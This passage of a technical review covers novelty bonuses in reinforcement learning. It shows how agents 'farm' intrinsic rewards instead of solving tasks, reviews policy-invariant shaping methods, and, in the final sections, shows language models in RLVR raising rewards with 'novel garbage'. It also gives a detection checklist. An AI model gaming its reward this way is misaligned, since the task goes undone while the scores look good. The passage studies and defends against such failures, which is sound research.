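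- He thought agents might farm because they discovered farming before they found the goal. Starting them in the goal room early in training should have left at most 4 farmers out of 20, but 10 farmed, compared with 9 under normal training.
- He predicted that only about 3 of 20 agents would solve DoorKey at a cost of 0.1 per press, and all 20 did.
- He predicted that 12 of 20 agents would farm in KeyCorridor at the fastest growth rate, and none did so at the end of training.

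The experiments are therefore good evidence that PPO can fail in this way, but they don't give a reliable rule for predicting when it will. They come from a single author and cover two small gridworlds and one learning algorithm. He varied few of PPO's settings and never changed the one that rewards randomness, which could matter because the failing policies were nearly random. His program also failed to detect door openings in the first training episode of each parallel environment. The limit of 0.75 doesn't depend on that error, but the training results might.

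### Rewards chosen by search

One way to avoid such exploits might be to search for a reward that works well in practice. Metoyer (2026) tried this in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* with four needs, which the agent reduced by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, or opening or closing a door or box. The search set the weight of each need, how much an event reduced it and how fast it grew back. An evolutionary method and a random search each tried 120 candidates on DoorKey and on another task involving a key and a door.

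The reward that the evolutionary method chose also helped on a harder version of KeyCorridor that the search had not used. Its success rate averaged 46% over all of training, compared with 6% for an episodic novelty bonus and 0.4% for the task reward alone. But by the end, only 4 of 20 runs had solved the task. With the hand-designed reward from the earlier study, all 20 runs solved it, probably in part because Metoyer had specified which key and door events mattered.

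He then retrained agents on DoorKey with the chosen reward and a free reset action. Their average success rate over training fell from 83% to 14%, and the number of runs that solved the task fell from 20 to 4. Agents trained on the task reward alone had averaged 29% in a separate set of runs. The reset action had not existed during the search, so the search could not reject a reward that was vulnerable to it. A designer can include known exploits in the search but will still miss unknown ones. This study has the same author and learning algorithm as the first, and similar tasks, so it is only a limited confirmation.

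### An alarm that a count bonus ignores

In Metoyer's experiments, the best policy solves the task, but the learning algorithm fails to find it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, by Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, examines the opposite problem, in which the policy that collects the most bonus explores poorly. The analysis includes no task reward, so the question is whether the bonus leads the agent to learn about its environment.

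The agent faces a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. Its first action chooses permanently between two modes:

- Inspection tells the agent whether the alarm will ever ring, and then leaves the machine's display switched off.
- Play keeps the display on but does not answer the question.

The agent can observe the alarm in both modes. The display shows one of four labels, 0 to 3, and the agent can partly control which one by pressing buttons. The rest is random and follows a rule the agent already knows, so the agent learns nothing about the machine from the display.

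After the first step, display observations alternate with alarm observations. An alarm observation is 0 unless the alarm is ringing, and a display that is switched off also gives 0, so an inspecting agent sees 0 almost every time. Under a count bonus of 1/√n for the nth appearance of a label, it earns a total bonus of about 200 over 10,000 observations. An agent in play mode can press the button that produces labels 2 and 3 with equal probability. Over the same number of observations, it sees 0 about 5,000 times and each of the other two labels about 2,500 times, for a total bonus of about 337.

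Viteri and colleagues prove that over any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the count bonus skips the inspection. The bonus is computable and exhaustible, but it still rewards variety from which the agent learns nothing.

The agent will find it hard to get the answer it skipped any other way. If the alarm rings, the agent eventually finds out. If the alarm has been silent for a million steps, it may still ring later, and no amount of further silence can make the agent certain that it won't. An agent that inspects loses nothing by missing the display, because it knows the display's rule and can simulate its output.

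Several other rewards fail in the same environment. If the bonus is the surprisal of each observation, the best policy skips the inspection at every discount factor below 1. The same is true if the bonus is empowerment, which measures how much the agent's actions can influence what it will observe, because the display responds to buttons only in play mode.

### Rewards that do favour the informative action

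Information gain and the Brier reward, both based on changes in the agent's beliefs, favour inspection over every finite horizon and at every discount factor below 1. The Brier reward adds up the squared changes in the probabilities that the agent gives to the possible environments.

Viteri and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where there are finitely many possible environments and the agent initially gives each one a positive probability. If one policy can reproduce everything another would have observed, but not the reverse, the first policy has higher total information gain and higher total Brier reward. With infinitely many possible environments, the result needs further conditions. In the alarm example, the alarm can ring after infinitely many different delays, so total information gain over an unlimited time can't separate the policies.

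How a reward measures a change in beliefs also matters. Suppose an agent can learn four random bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. It starts with a probability of 1/16 for each of the 16 combinations. This table gives the total reward for each option without discounting:

| Reward for a change in beliefs | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
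| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 1.88 | 3 |

An agent rewarded for absolute changes prefers to learn less, because it receives a full payment for each small step.

One proposed score always increases when exploration improves. It measures how well the agent could use its own observations to simulate what other policies would have observed. The score exists for any set of possible environments, but no algorithm can calculate it accurately in every case. In a small planning study with 22 sets of environments, a simplified version led to lower simulation errors than the Brier reward in 18 sets, tied in 2 and did worse in 2. An earlier test had found no improvement over the Brier reward in any case.

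The proofs concern exactly optimal policies in environments built to expose a weakness. They show what a count bonus can favour, but not how often it does so in games or other practical tasks.

### A checklist for detecting farming

A designer can look for farming with the following checks:

1. **Log the task reward and the bonus separately.** In Metoyer's DoorKey experiments, agents with the reset action earned an average intrinsic return of 0.71 to 0.74 and almost never solved the task. In the settings without it where every run succeeded, the return was 0.56 to 0.74. The intrinsic return alone could not reveal which agents were failing.

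2. **Evaluate the agent on the task reward alone.** The designer should freeze the policy, run it in new episodes and leave the bonus out of the score. An agent whose bonus rises while its task score falls deserves a closer look.

3. **Count paid repeats per step.** These include picking up the same object or returning to the same room for another bonus. Counts per episode can mislead, because failing agents have longer episodes. Metoyer's first rule labelled an agent a farmer if it repeated a paid event more than 5 times per episode. In one setting, PPO with no bonus at all typically picked up the key 5.7 times.

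4. **Train the same agent without the bonus.** It should have the same training budget and several random seeds. If it does better on the task, the bonus is probably a distraction. The variation between its own runs also shows how large a difference in behaviour has to be before it means anything.

5. **Compare the bonus with the break-even point.** With a shared discount factor, this is (1 − γ) times the agent's estimate of its future task reward. If the agent can still collect a larger bonus than that at every step late in training, farming remains worthwhile.

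6. **Watch some episodes.** Burda and colleagues discovered their agents' attraction to danger in this way. A map of where the agent spends its time is quicker to read, but it doesn't show the order of events.

7. **List the ways the agent could affect the signal.** It might clear a memory, change its own observations or trigger a sensor. The designer can make each of these easy to do in a test environment and retrain the agent with both rewards active.

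If these checks show that the agent is farming its bonus, the designer should calculate, if possible, whether the best policy for the combined reward also farms. If it does, as in the alarm environment, better training will not help and the designer has to change the reward. If the best policy solves the task, removing the exploit or penalising it may be enough, as it was in DoorKey.

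## Keeping the bonus from changing the best policy

A designer can rule out one cause of farming by adding the bonus in a form that provably leaves the best policies for the task unchanged, a property called policy invariance. EIPO, which adjusts the bonus weight during training, has no such proof. The original proof of policy invariance, from 1999, covers rewards that depend only on the states an agent moves between. A novelty bonus also depends on the agent's past, so the designer has to convert it first.

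### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means adding a reward that guides an agent towards its goal. Like a novelty bonus, this added reward can change the best policy. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for moving towards a goal. It learned to ride in small circles, collecting the reward each time it approached the goal but never reaching it.

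Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of shaping to the form of the reward, and gave a form that avoids them. The designer chooses a potential φ(s), which is a number for each state, such as its closeness to the goal. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent then receives the extra reward

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Moving to a state with a higher potential earns a reward, and moving back costs about as much. Over an episode of N steps, the discounted sum of these rewards is

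[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + … = γ^N φ(s_N) − φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes because every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with opposite signs and the same discount, and so cancels. If the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, only −φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't choose its starting state, so no policy can change this amount.

For example, suppose that γ = 0.9 and the starting state has a potential of 2. Two routes pass through different states and end after three steps:

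| Step | Potentials on route 1 | Discounted reward | Potentials on route 2 | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 → 5 | 2.50 | 2 → 10 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 5 → 3 | −2.07 | 10 → 5 | −4.95 |
| 3 | 3 → 0 | −2.43 | 5 → 0 | −4.05 |
| Total | | −2.00 | | −2.00 |

Both totals are −2, even though route 2 looks much better after one step. From any later state s, the extra reward likewise lowers the value of every action by φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same, even if the designer has chosen a poor potential.

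In episodic tasks, the final potential must be zero, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) credits to Grześ (2017). If a final state in the example kept a potential of 5, ending there would add 0.9³ × 5 = 3.6 to the return, giving the agent a reason to prefer that state. In a task that never ends, the last term goes to zero as γ^N shrinks, provided that the potentials are bounded.

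*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that the form is necessary for the guarantee to hold in every environment. Any other reward for moving between states changes the best policy in at least one environment. A designer has more freedom within a single known task. For example, adding an extra reward equal to the task reward doubles the total and leaves the best policy unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) derives the full set of changes that preserve the best policies of a given task.

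### Why a novelty bonus does not fit

A count bonus depends on how often the agent has visited a state, so no fixed potential for each state can produce it. If an agent walks from a hall with potential 2 to a side room with potential 5 and back, with γ = 0.99, shaping adds 2.95 on the way out and subtracts 2.99 on the way back, after discounting. A count bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state, adds reward on both steps, and the trip still adds about 0.2 on the hundredth visit to each place.

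*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that giving a milestone bonus only once stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly but can still change which route the agent prefers. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the task reward of 1 is 10 steps away, and a detour that adds 5 steps earns a bonus of 0.1 once per episode. The detour reduces the discounted task reward from 0.904 to 0.860. This loss of 0.044 is smaller than the discounted bonus, so the best policy for the combined reward takes the detour in every episode.

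*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise concludes that novelty bonuses are not potential-based and can change the best policy. According to *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, this is true of NovelD and E3B, an elliptical bonus that resets every episode.

The designer can use the novelty score as the potential instead of adding it to the reward as a bonus. The agent then receives a reward for entering an unfamiliar place and loses it on leaving. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that a potential can change over time without affecting the best policy, but the program must subtract the same value when the agent leaves that it used when the agent entered. If a place has an RND error of 0.5 when the agent enters, and the program recalculates it as 0.4 before the agent leaves, the two terms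 no longer cancel and the agent keeps part of the 0.1 difference.

### Deducting the bonus at the end of the episode

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, convert an existing bonus without asking the designer for a potential. Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), pays the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode and then deducts all of it. If F_t is the bonus at step t and the episode has N steps, the payment on the last step is

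−(F₀/γ^(N−1) + F₁/γ^(N−2) + … + F_{N−2}/γ)

Dividing each bonus by a power of γ offsets the discounting between the bonus and its later deduction. In a three-step episode with γ = 0.9 and bonuses of 1 and 0.5, the deduction at the final step is 1/0.81 + 0.5/0.9 = 1.79. The discounted total is 1 + 0.45 − 0.81 × 1.79 = 0.

Let U_t be the return from the bonuses alone, meaning their discounted sum from step t onwards. The bonus at step t is then F_t = U_t − γU_{t+1}, which is a difference of potentials with φ_t = −U_t. Only the final potential needs to change, and the program never has to calculate the others.

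At any step, the final deduction will cancel whatever bonus the agent collects from then on. It will also subtract the bonuses already collected, but the agent's next action can't change that amount. The action therefore affects only the task return. This argument requires episodes that end and a bonus that doesn't depend on later actions. RND and prediction error in learned features meet the second condition, but empowerment generally doesn't.

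A bonus that adds up to zero can still guide learning because the agent receives it immediately and it is subtracted much later. The agent may explore for a long time before it learns that the bonus has no lasting value, but if it learns this before it has solved the task, it stops exploring too soon. It may also learn to avoid the places where episodes end, which often include the goal, because most steps bring a small positive bonus and the last step brings a large negative one.

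Forbes and colleagues therefore added a normalised version, which subtracts a running average from each bonus before giving it to the agent, so that the bonuses and the final deduction are zero on average. They compared the versions in Cliff Walking, a grid where a simple Q-learning agent can find the goal without a bonus. With plain RND, the agent kept exploring and didn't reach the goal. Unnormalised PBIM also failed, while normalised PBIM matched the agent without a bonus over ten runs. The policy-invariance proof covers both versions of PBIM, so their different results must come from how the agent learned.

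### Choosing when to deduct it

Generalised reward matching lets the designer choose when to deduct each bonus. A matching function m(t, i) gives the share of the bonus from step i that the program deducts at step t:

payment at step t = F_t − Σ m(t, i) × F_i/γ^(t−i), summed over all steps i up to t

The shares for each bonus must add up to 1, and the program can't deduct a bonus before giving it. Like PBIM, the method assumes that a bonus doesn't depend on later actions. Forbes and colleagues prove that reward matching covers exactly the potential-based rewards that preserve the best policies.

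They tested a simple rule that deducts each bonus D steps after the agent receives it, or on the episode's last step if that comes first. With D = 0, the bonus disappears. With a D longer than the episode, the rule becomes PBIM. With D = 1, the agent receives F_t − F_{t−1}/γ, which is roughly the increase in novelty since the previous step.

The test used DoorKey on an 8 × 8 grid, with episodes of at most 640 steps. PPO received a bonus of α/n for the nth visit to a place within an episode. These results are for α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the setting in which the plain bonus changes the best policy most often:

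| Reward | Training steps until the agent reliably reached the goal | Average episode length |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Never | 634.8 |
| Plain bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM | Never | 634.7 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Deduction after 10 steps | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| Deduction after 10 steps, normalised | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Deduction after 1 step | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
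| Deduction after 1 step, normalised | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

Most of the converted bonuses led to faster learning and shorter routes than the plain bonus. The agent with normalised PBIM still took about 15 more steps than the best agent, although both agents' rewards have the same best policies. A very short delay produced the most efficient agent but slowed its training, probably because an agent learns more easily that a bonus is worthless if the deduction follows at once.

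The table appears to show one trained agent per row, with 16 copies of the environment running in parallel, so small differences may be due to chance. The advantage also depends on the setting. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the plain bonus rarely changes the best policy, and the agent with it learned in 1.46 million steps, compared with 1.67 million for the agent with normalised PBIM. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues found that reward matching reduced distraction only some of the time in other MiniGrid tasks.

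### Removing the bonus before training ends

Policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which Behboudian and colleagues published in 2022, multiplies the bonus by a coefficient that starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each episode until it reaches zero. The agent then trains on the task reward alone.

The guarantee places no condition on the bonus. But it applies only once the bonus has reached zero, and it assumes that enough training remains for the agent to unlearn any habits it picked up from the bonus. In effect, PIES is a linear decay schedule that ends at zero, with the same risk that the bonus fades too early.

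### Correcting only the misleading bonuses

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, object that the earlier conversions, PBIM and reward matching, remove more than necessary. Both eventually cancel every bonus, including those that lead the agent towards the task reward. Their alternative, ADOPS, corrects a bonus only where it would make an action that is worse for the task look better, or one that is better for the task look worse.

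ADOPS needs separate value estimates for the two rewards, as in RND. Let V_E and V_I be the values of the current state for the task and for the bonus, and let Q_E be the task value of the action. The program calculates the gap between the state's combined value and the action's:

gap = (V_E + V_I) − (Q_E + F + γV_I(s′))

It then adds a correction to the bonus F:

- If Q_E < V_E, the correction is min(0, gap − ε), where ε is a tiny positive number.
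- If Q_E ≥ V_E, the correction is max(0, gap).

Suppose V_E = 1 and V_I = 0.5, for a total of 1.5. A door to a side wing has a task value of 0.8, a bonus of 0.6 and a discounted future bonus of 0.4. Its total is 1.8, so the agent would choose it even though it is worse than average for the task. ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 0.3, which brings the total to just under 1.5. Another door has a task value of 1.1, a bonus of 0.1 and a discounted future bonus of 0.1, for a total of 1.3. ADOPS raises its bonus to 0.3, which brings the total to 1.5.

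ADOPS makes these corrections at every step, so it also works in tasks without episodes and with bonuses that depend on later actions. It can also preserve useful bonuses. For example, if the bonus equaled the task reward, an ideal version of ADOPS would leave it unchanged, whereas reward matching would cancel it.

The proof assumes exact values for the current policy. It also assumes that the learning algorithm never settles on an unstable policy, meaning one where the agent could change its action in a single state to one that is no worse before the change and strictly better after it. A competent algorithm should usually meet that condition. Exact values are harder to obtain, especially early in training. If the agent has hardly ever received task reward, Q_E and V_E are both near zero, and small estimation errors determine which of the two rules applies. Forbes and colleagues therefore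 also tested ADOPES, a variant that starts without corrections and phases them in during training.

### The test in Montezuma's Revenge

Forbes and colleagues compared these methods using PPO and RND. They ran each method 20 times, except reward matching (10 runs per version) and PBIM (one run per version).

PBIM never scored, and its agents almost immediately settled on standing still. Its final deduction divides early bonuses by a power of the intrinsic discount factor γ. With γ at 0.99 and episodes of up to 4,500 steps, a bonus of 1 at the start of the longest episodes leads to a deduction of more than 10^19. In DoorKey, which has at most 640 steps, the same γ gives a deduction of about 620. With γ at 0.999, even 4,500 steps would give only about 90, so the failure depends on the discount factor as well as on episode length.

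Reward matching avoids such very large deductions if the delay is short. Shorter delays worked better in single trial runs, so Forbes and colleagues used a delay of D = 1 for the full comparison. Reward matching still scored lower than plain RND, both with normalisation (p = 0.009) and without it (p = 0.031).

PIES did well at first. Its coefficient was scheduled to reach zero halfway through training, and as it approached zero, the scores dropped sharply and never recovered. The final difference from RND was not statistically significant (p = 0.059).

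ADOPS and its variants all finished with higher scores than the earlier conversions. ADOPES scored highest and was the only method reported to beat plain RND by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.038). A version of ADOPES with half the usual bonus weight learned fastest. This suggests that PIES did well early because RND's standard weight was too high for the task, and PIES used better weights as it reduced the bonus to zero.

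The researchers conclude from these results that the earlier methods are "effectively unsuitable" for complex environments with long episodes that need a lot of exploration. For PBIM with a discount factor of 0.99, the arithmetic alone supports this. The case against PIES is weaker because the researchers tried only one decay rate. ADOPES's advantage over RND rests on one game and is one of many comparisons, so it needs repeating elsewhere. The scores measure how well the agents learned, not whether the corrections preserved the best policy.

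### Information and opportunity

PBIM and reward matching later cancel the bonus, regardless of what it measures. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) starts instead from what a bonus should measure. It treats learning itself as a decision problem, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), whose state combines the agent's current situation with everything the agent has observed during training. A learning algorithm such as PPO is then a policy for this larger problem.

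They illustrate the idea with a caterpillar on a weed that gives it a reward of 21 at every step. Moving to a nearby bush gives a reward of −5. The bush has a 10% chance of giving 150 per step and otherwise gives nothing. With γ = 0.95, the expected return is 21/0.05 = 420 for staying on the weed and 600 for trying the bush and coming back if it is empty.

Many common algorithms ignore their own future learning, so they would compare only fixed plans. Moving to the bush for good is worth 280 on average, less than the 420 for staying, so a caterpillar using such an algorithm would never look. A bonus for new information can make up for this mistake.

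Lidayan and colleagues split the value of the agent's situation into two parts. The value of opportunity is the reward the best learner could expect from the agent's physical state if that learner had learned nothing so far. The value of information is how much the agent's observations add to that expected reward. A position close to a known goal has a high value of opportunity. Searching an empty part of a maze has value as information because it leaves fewer places to look, whereas watching random television pictures has none.

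Count bonuses and prediction errors approximate the value of information, and a reward for approaching a goal approximates the value of opportunity. A bonus misleads the agent where it approximates that value poorly. Even a bonus that measures information gain exactly can distract the agent in an environment full of facts irrelevant to the task.

Applying potential-based shaping to the larger problem fixes this. The potential φ(h) depends on the whole history h, and the bonus at each step is γφ(h′) − φ(h), where h′ is the history one step later. By the same telescoping sum, this bonus doesn't change which learning algorithm is best.

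One test of this used a system that trains other agents to learn. Each agent had 10 pulls on two slot machines, which paid out with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The system received a bonus equal to the number of times the agent had pulled the first machine to pay out, which encouraged agents to keep pulling that machine. Adding the bonus directly to the reward produced agents that stayed with the worse machine whenever it paid out first. Using the bonus as a potential helped the system find good agents sooner and didn't prevent it from reaching the best strategy.

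### A potential that only rises

This guarantee concerns learning over the agent's whole lifetime. But a designer usually wants a good final policy, and ordinary training maximizes return over one episode. The potential at the end of an episode isn't zero, so a policy could increase its return by raising that potential.

Lidayan and colleagues prove that this gain eventually becomes negligible if the potential never falls and has an upper limit. For an episode of N steps that begins with history h, and ends with history h_N,

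combined return = task return − φ(h) + γ^N φ(h_N)

The term φ(h) is the same for every policy, so only φ(h_N) can give one policy an advantage over another, and that advantage is at most the amount the potential rises during the episode. If the potential can rise by no more than 100 over all of training, it can rise by 1 or more in at most 100 episodes. After the last of these, a policy that maximises the combined return gains less than 1 from the potential, so its task return is less than 1 below the best possible. The same reasoning works for any margin, however small.

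A potential of this kind, such as the number of different states visited so far, meets the stricter form of exhaustibility, in which the total bonus is limited. But the theorem doesn't limit how long the potential can keep rising, and the last large rise may come very late. The potential also stops rising if the agent stops exploring.

The proof requires all episodes to have the same length. Once the potential has levelled off, each further step reduces the reward by (1 − γ)φ(h), which is 0.5 when φ = 50 and γ = 0.99. An agent could avoid these penalties by ending the episode early, so the program has to subtract the penalties for all the missing steps when that happens.

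Lidayan and colleagues also object to deducting the bonus at the end of each episode, as PBIM does. An agent that maps half a building in one episode still has that knowledge in the next, so a potential that measures the value of information shouldn't drop to zero when the episode ends. Their potential carries over between episodes, but its guarantee is weaker. PBIM preserves the best policies in every episode, while their method preserves them only approximately, and only after the potential has almost stopped rising.

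### Levers and Mountain Car

Their simplest test has a single state and 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10 every time the agent pulls it. The potential is the number of different levers tried so far. With γ = 0.9, after the agent has tried k levers, pulling a new one gives a bonus of 0.9(k + 1) − k, and pulling a familiar one gives 0.9k − k. The bonus for a new lever is always 0.9 higher. Once the agent has tried every lever, every pull gives the same bonus.

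Over 32 runs, DQN agents with this reward tried more levers on average than agents that relied on random actions, and still learned to pull the right one every time. Lidayan and colleagues also tried a bonus of 10 times the entropy of the last 10 pulls. Those agents kept switching between the right lever and others because they got more reward from variety than from the task. Pulling ten different levers in a row gives an entropy of 2.3 nats, which would make the bonus 23 per step.

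In Mountain Car, a harder problem, a car starts in a valley and has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to reach a goal on the other. It receives a reward of −1 at every step, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. Moving away from the bottom in either direction helps the car, so it seems sensible to reward displacement, its distance from the bottom.

PPO agents that received a bonus of 4 times their displacement at each step climbed further early in training but then learned to avoid the goal. A car with an average displacement above 0.25 gets a bonus larger than the 1 it loses per step, and reaching the goal ends this gain. Using displacement as an ordinary potential removed the incentive to avoid the goal but didn't help the agents learn, possibly because each time the car rolled back down, it lost the reward it had gained by climbing.

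The version that worked used the maximum displacement reached so far in training as the potential. This potential is bounded because the track is, and it never falls, so the car can roll back for a run-up without reducing it. The program smooths the recorded maximum by moving it halfway towards each new one, since the car sometimes gets further by luck before it can do so reliably. Over 10 runs, agents with this potential explored further and reached the goal sooner than the others, and they didn't learn to avoid the goal.

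A bonus based on the latest prediction error doesn't fit the theorem directly, because the error rises and falls. Lidayan and colleagues replaced it with two potentials. One is the error of a frozen model in each state, and the other is the best accuracy the learning model has reached on a fixed set of transitions. The program can update the frozen model and the set between batches of episodes, but not during an episode.

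In a test with eight states and a noisy television near the start, agents given a large enough prediction-error bonus learned to watch the television. Agents with the two potentials found the distant reward faster than agents without a bonus. The test somewhat favored the method, because the researchers set the frozen model's errors by hand, making them larger in the half of the environment that contained the reward.

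### What the guarantees leave open

Policy invariance means that the bonus doesn't change the best policy, but an algorithm may still never find that policy. PPO failed to solve Metoyer's tasks with a capped reward even though the best policy solved them. Unnormalised PBIM has a complete proof of policy invariance, but it still left agents stuck in both DoorKey and Cliff Walking.

A bonus that cancels may also guide the agent less. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent with a fixed potential makes the same learning updates as an agent without shaping whose initial estimates are based on that potential. A fixed potential therefore acts as initial guesses that the agent corrects as it learns. Potentials that change during training don't reduce to initial guesses in the same way, so they can keep directing the agent towards whatever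 is new. *Reward-Zero* (2026) notes that recent attempts to convert learned bonuses still trade off guarantees against performance.

Ordinary implementation steps can also break a guarantee. If a program divides rewards by a running standard deviation after the conversion, it may add a bonus at one scale and subtract it at another. Clipping after the conversion causes a similar problem. In the three-step PBIM example, a lower limit of −1 would reduce the final deduction from 1.79 to 1 and leave the agent with a discounted gain of 0.64. The designer should therefore scale and clip the raw bonus before converting it, and use the same γ for the conversion and for the return that includes the bonus.

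## Using novelty bonuses when training language models

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math exercises or coding tasks with automatic tests. The reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model never solves a hard problem, it learns as little from its attempts as an agent that never enters room 20 of the corridor. Several research groups have therefore added novelty bonuses to RLVR, with conflicting results.

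### Groups of sampled answers

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, each action adds one token, and an episode is one complete response. The reward usually arrives only at the end, and the discount factor is commonly 1. Adding a given token to a given text always has the same result, so the environment contains no randomness. But the model can always write new text, so a novelty bonus can keep rewarding it for doing so, just as it can keep rewarding a game-playing agent for watching a noisy television.

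Many systems train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and the program compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

As in PPO, training then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If one of four answers is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

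Researchers measure the trained model with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers to a problem is correct. They usually sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of these choices that contain no correct answer. With four answers, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct answer, so pass@2 is 0.5.

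### Why training narrows the range of answers

RLVR can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each of two problems. Its pass@1 is 40%, and its pass@8 is 98%. If training makes it certain to solve the first problem and unable to solve the second, pass@1 rises to 50%, but pass@8 falls to 50%.

Training also favours whichever solution the model already uses most. Suppose it solves a problem by algebra in 60% of its answers and by geometry in 20%. Both kinds of correct answer have the same advantage, but algebra appears three times as often, so training reinforces it three times as often. Over many updates, the model can stop using geometry.

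To measure the narrowing, *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* compares all the answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base gave during training with an equal number from the same models before training. The models in training solved problems faster at first, but over the whole run they solved fewer than the original models did through repeated sampling. They also gave fewer different answers to problems they had not yet solved. Groups with only wrong answers have zero advantage, so training on those problems could hardly have caused the narrowing, which must have spread from the problems the models had solved.

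Evidence is mixed on whether RLVR shrinks the set of problems a model can solve. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) cites evidence that untrained models overtake trained ones when k, the number of attempts per problem, is large, but also cites work in which prolonged training expanded the set.

### What counts as new in text

The simplest novelty measure uses only the final answer. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* tests a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that problem. Counting is feasible because the untrained models gave fewer than 50 different answers per problem on average, even over many samples. A model could earn the bonus by reasoning as usual and then writing an arbitrary number at the end, so the method excludes the final answer from the update, and the bonus changes only the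 reasoning that leads to it. Counting answers still can't distinguish two different proofs of the same result.

Another measure compares whole responses. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, use a small language model to turn each response into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. The novelty of a response is

1 − its highest cosine similarity to the stored responses

where a cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The program compares a response with others in its group and with the six most recent correct responses to the same problem. A model can increase this distance by changing the subject or writing incoherently. It could also rotate through many approaches and keep earning the bonus, because old responses drop out of the memory.

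In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) calculate the bonus from the model's hidden states, the vectors it produces while processing text. They average the last layer's vectors over the response, reduce the result to 512 numbers, and calculate its leverage score, which is the square of the unweighted elliptical bonus. In training, they start a new record for each group of responses and compare only within that group, so the bonus rewards variety within groups indefinitely.

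A leverage score is always below 1, whereas a distance between networks has no upper limit. If a response's score relative to the rest of the group is a, its score when the group includes it is a/(1 + a). With a bonus weight β below 1, a wrong answer therefore earns less than any correct one, however unusual it is. But if every answer in the group is wrong, training still favours the most unusual one.

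Punjwani and Goldblum apply RND to hidden states from three layers, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model. The bonus is the average error of three small predictor networks. Incoherent text can earn a large bonus, because it can produce hidden states unlike anything the predictors have learned and the error has no fixed maximum. A familiar solution can also start to look new again, as with other learned features, because the hidden states change as the language model trains.

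A better measure should reward a different method more than different wording. Hu and colleagues compared three measures in otherwise similar training runs, using Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. These are averages over six sets of mathematics problems:

| Measure of novelty | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| How improbable the model found its own response | 49.4 | 67.9 |
| New sequences of four tokens | 51.0 | 68.2 |
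| Distance between embeddings | 52.0 | 73.2 |

Embeddings had a much larger advantage at pass@16 than at pass@1, perhaps because paraphrases produce new token sequences without adding new ways to solve a problem. Embeddings also take more computation. Adding them to the rest of the method took about 200 seconds per training step, compared with 37 seconds for token sequences.

A designer can also test whether a novelty measure finds useful variety before adding the complications of training. Tuyls and colleagues had a fixed model write many answers to each problem, and their program chose a varied subset without knowing which were correct. They then counted how many answers a checker had to examine before finding a correct one. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, choosing answers with their leverage scores improved on random choice by more than 50% on four of the tasks. The model still has to write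 all the answers, but the method is useful when checking them takes a lot of work.

### Paying for novelty only when the answer is correct

A correctness gate pays the bonus only if the answer passes the check:

total reward = correctness reward + λ × novelty, if the answer is correct

total reward = correctness reward alone, if it is wrong

Here λ is the bonus weight. Suppose λ is 0.5, an ordinary correct solution has a novelty of 0.2, and a page of nonsense has a novelty of 3. Without the gate, the solution gets a total reward of 1.1 and the nonsense gets 1.5. With the gate, the nonsense gets 0, and no value of λ can give a wrong answer a higher reward than a correct one.

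Punjwani and Goldblum report that giving the bonus for every answer made training unstable, because the model could raise its reward by generating "novel garbage". This is bonus farming, and the model can keep doing it because the supply of new states is practically unlimited. A bonus based on counts of final answers is less vulnerable to this, because the bonus for a wrong answer shrinks each time the model repeats it.

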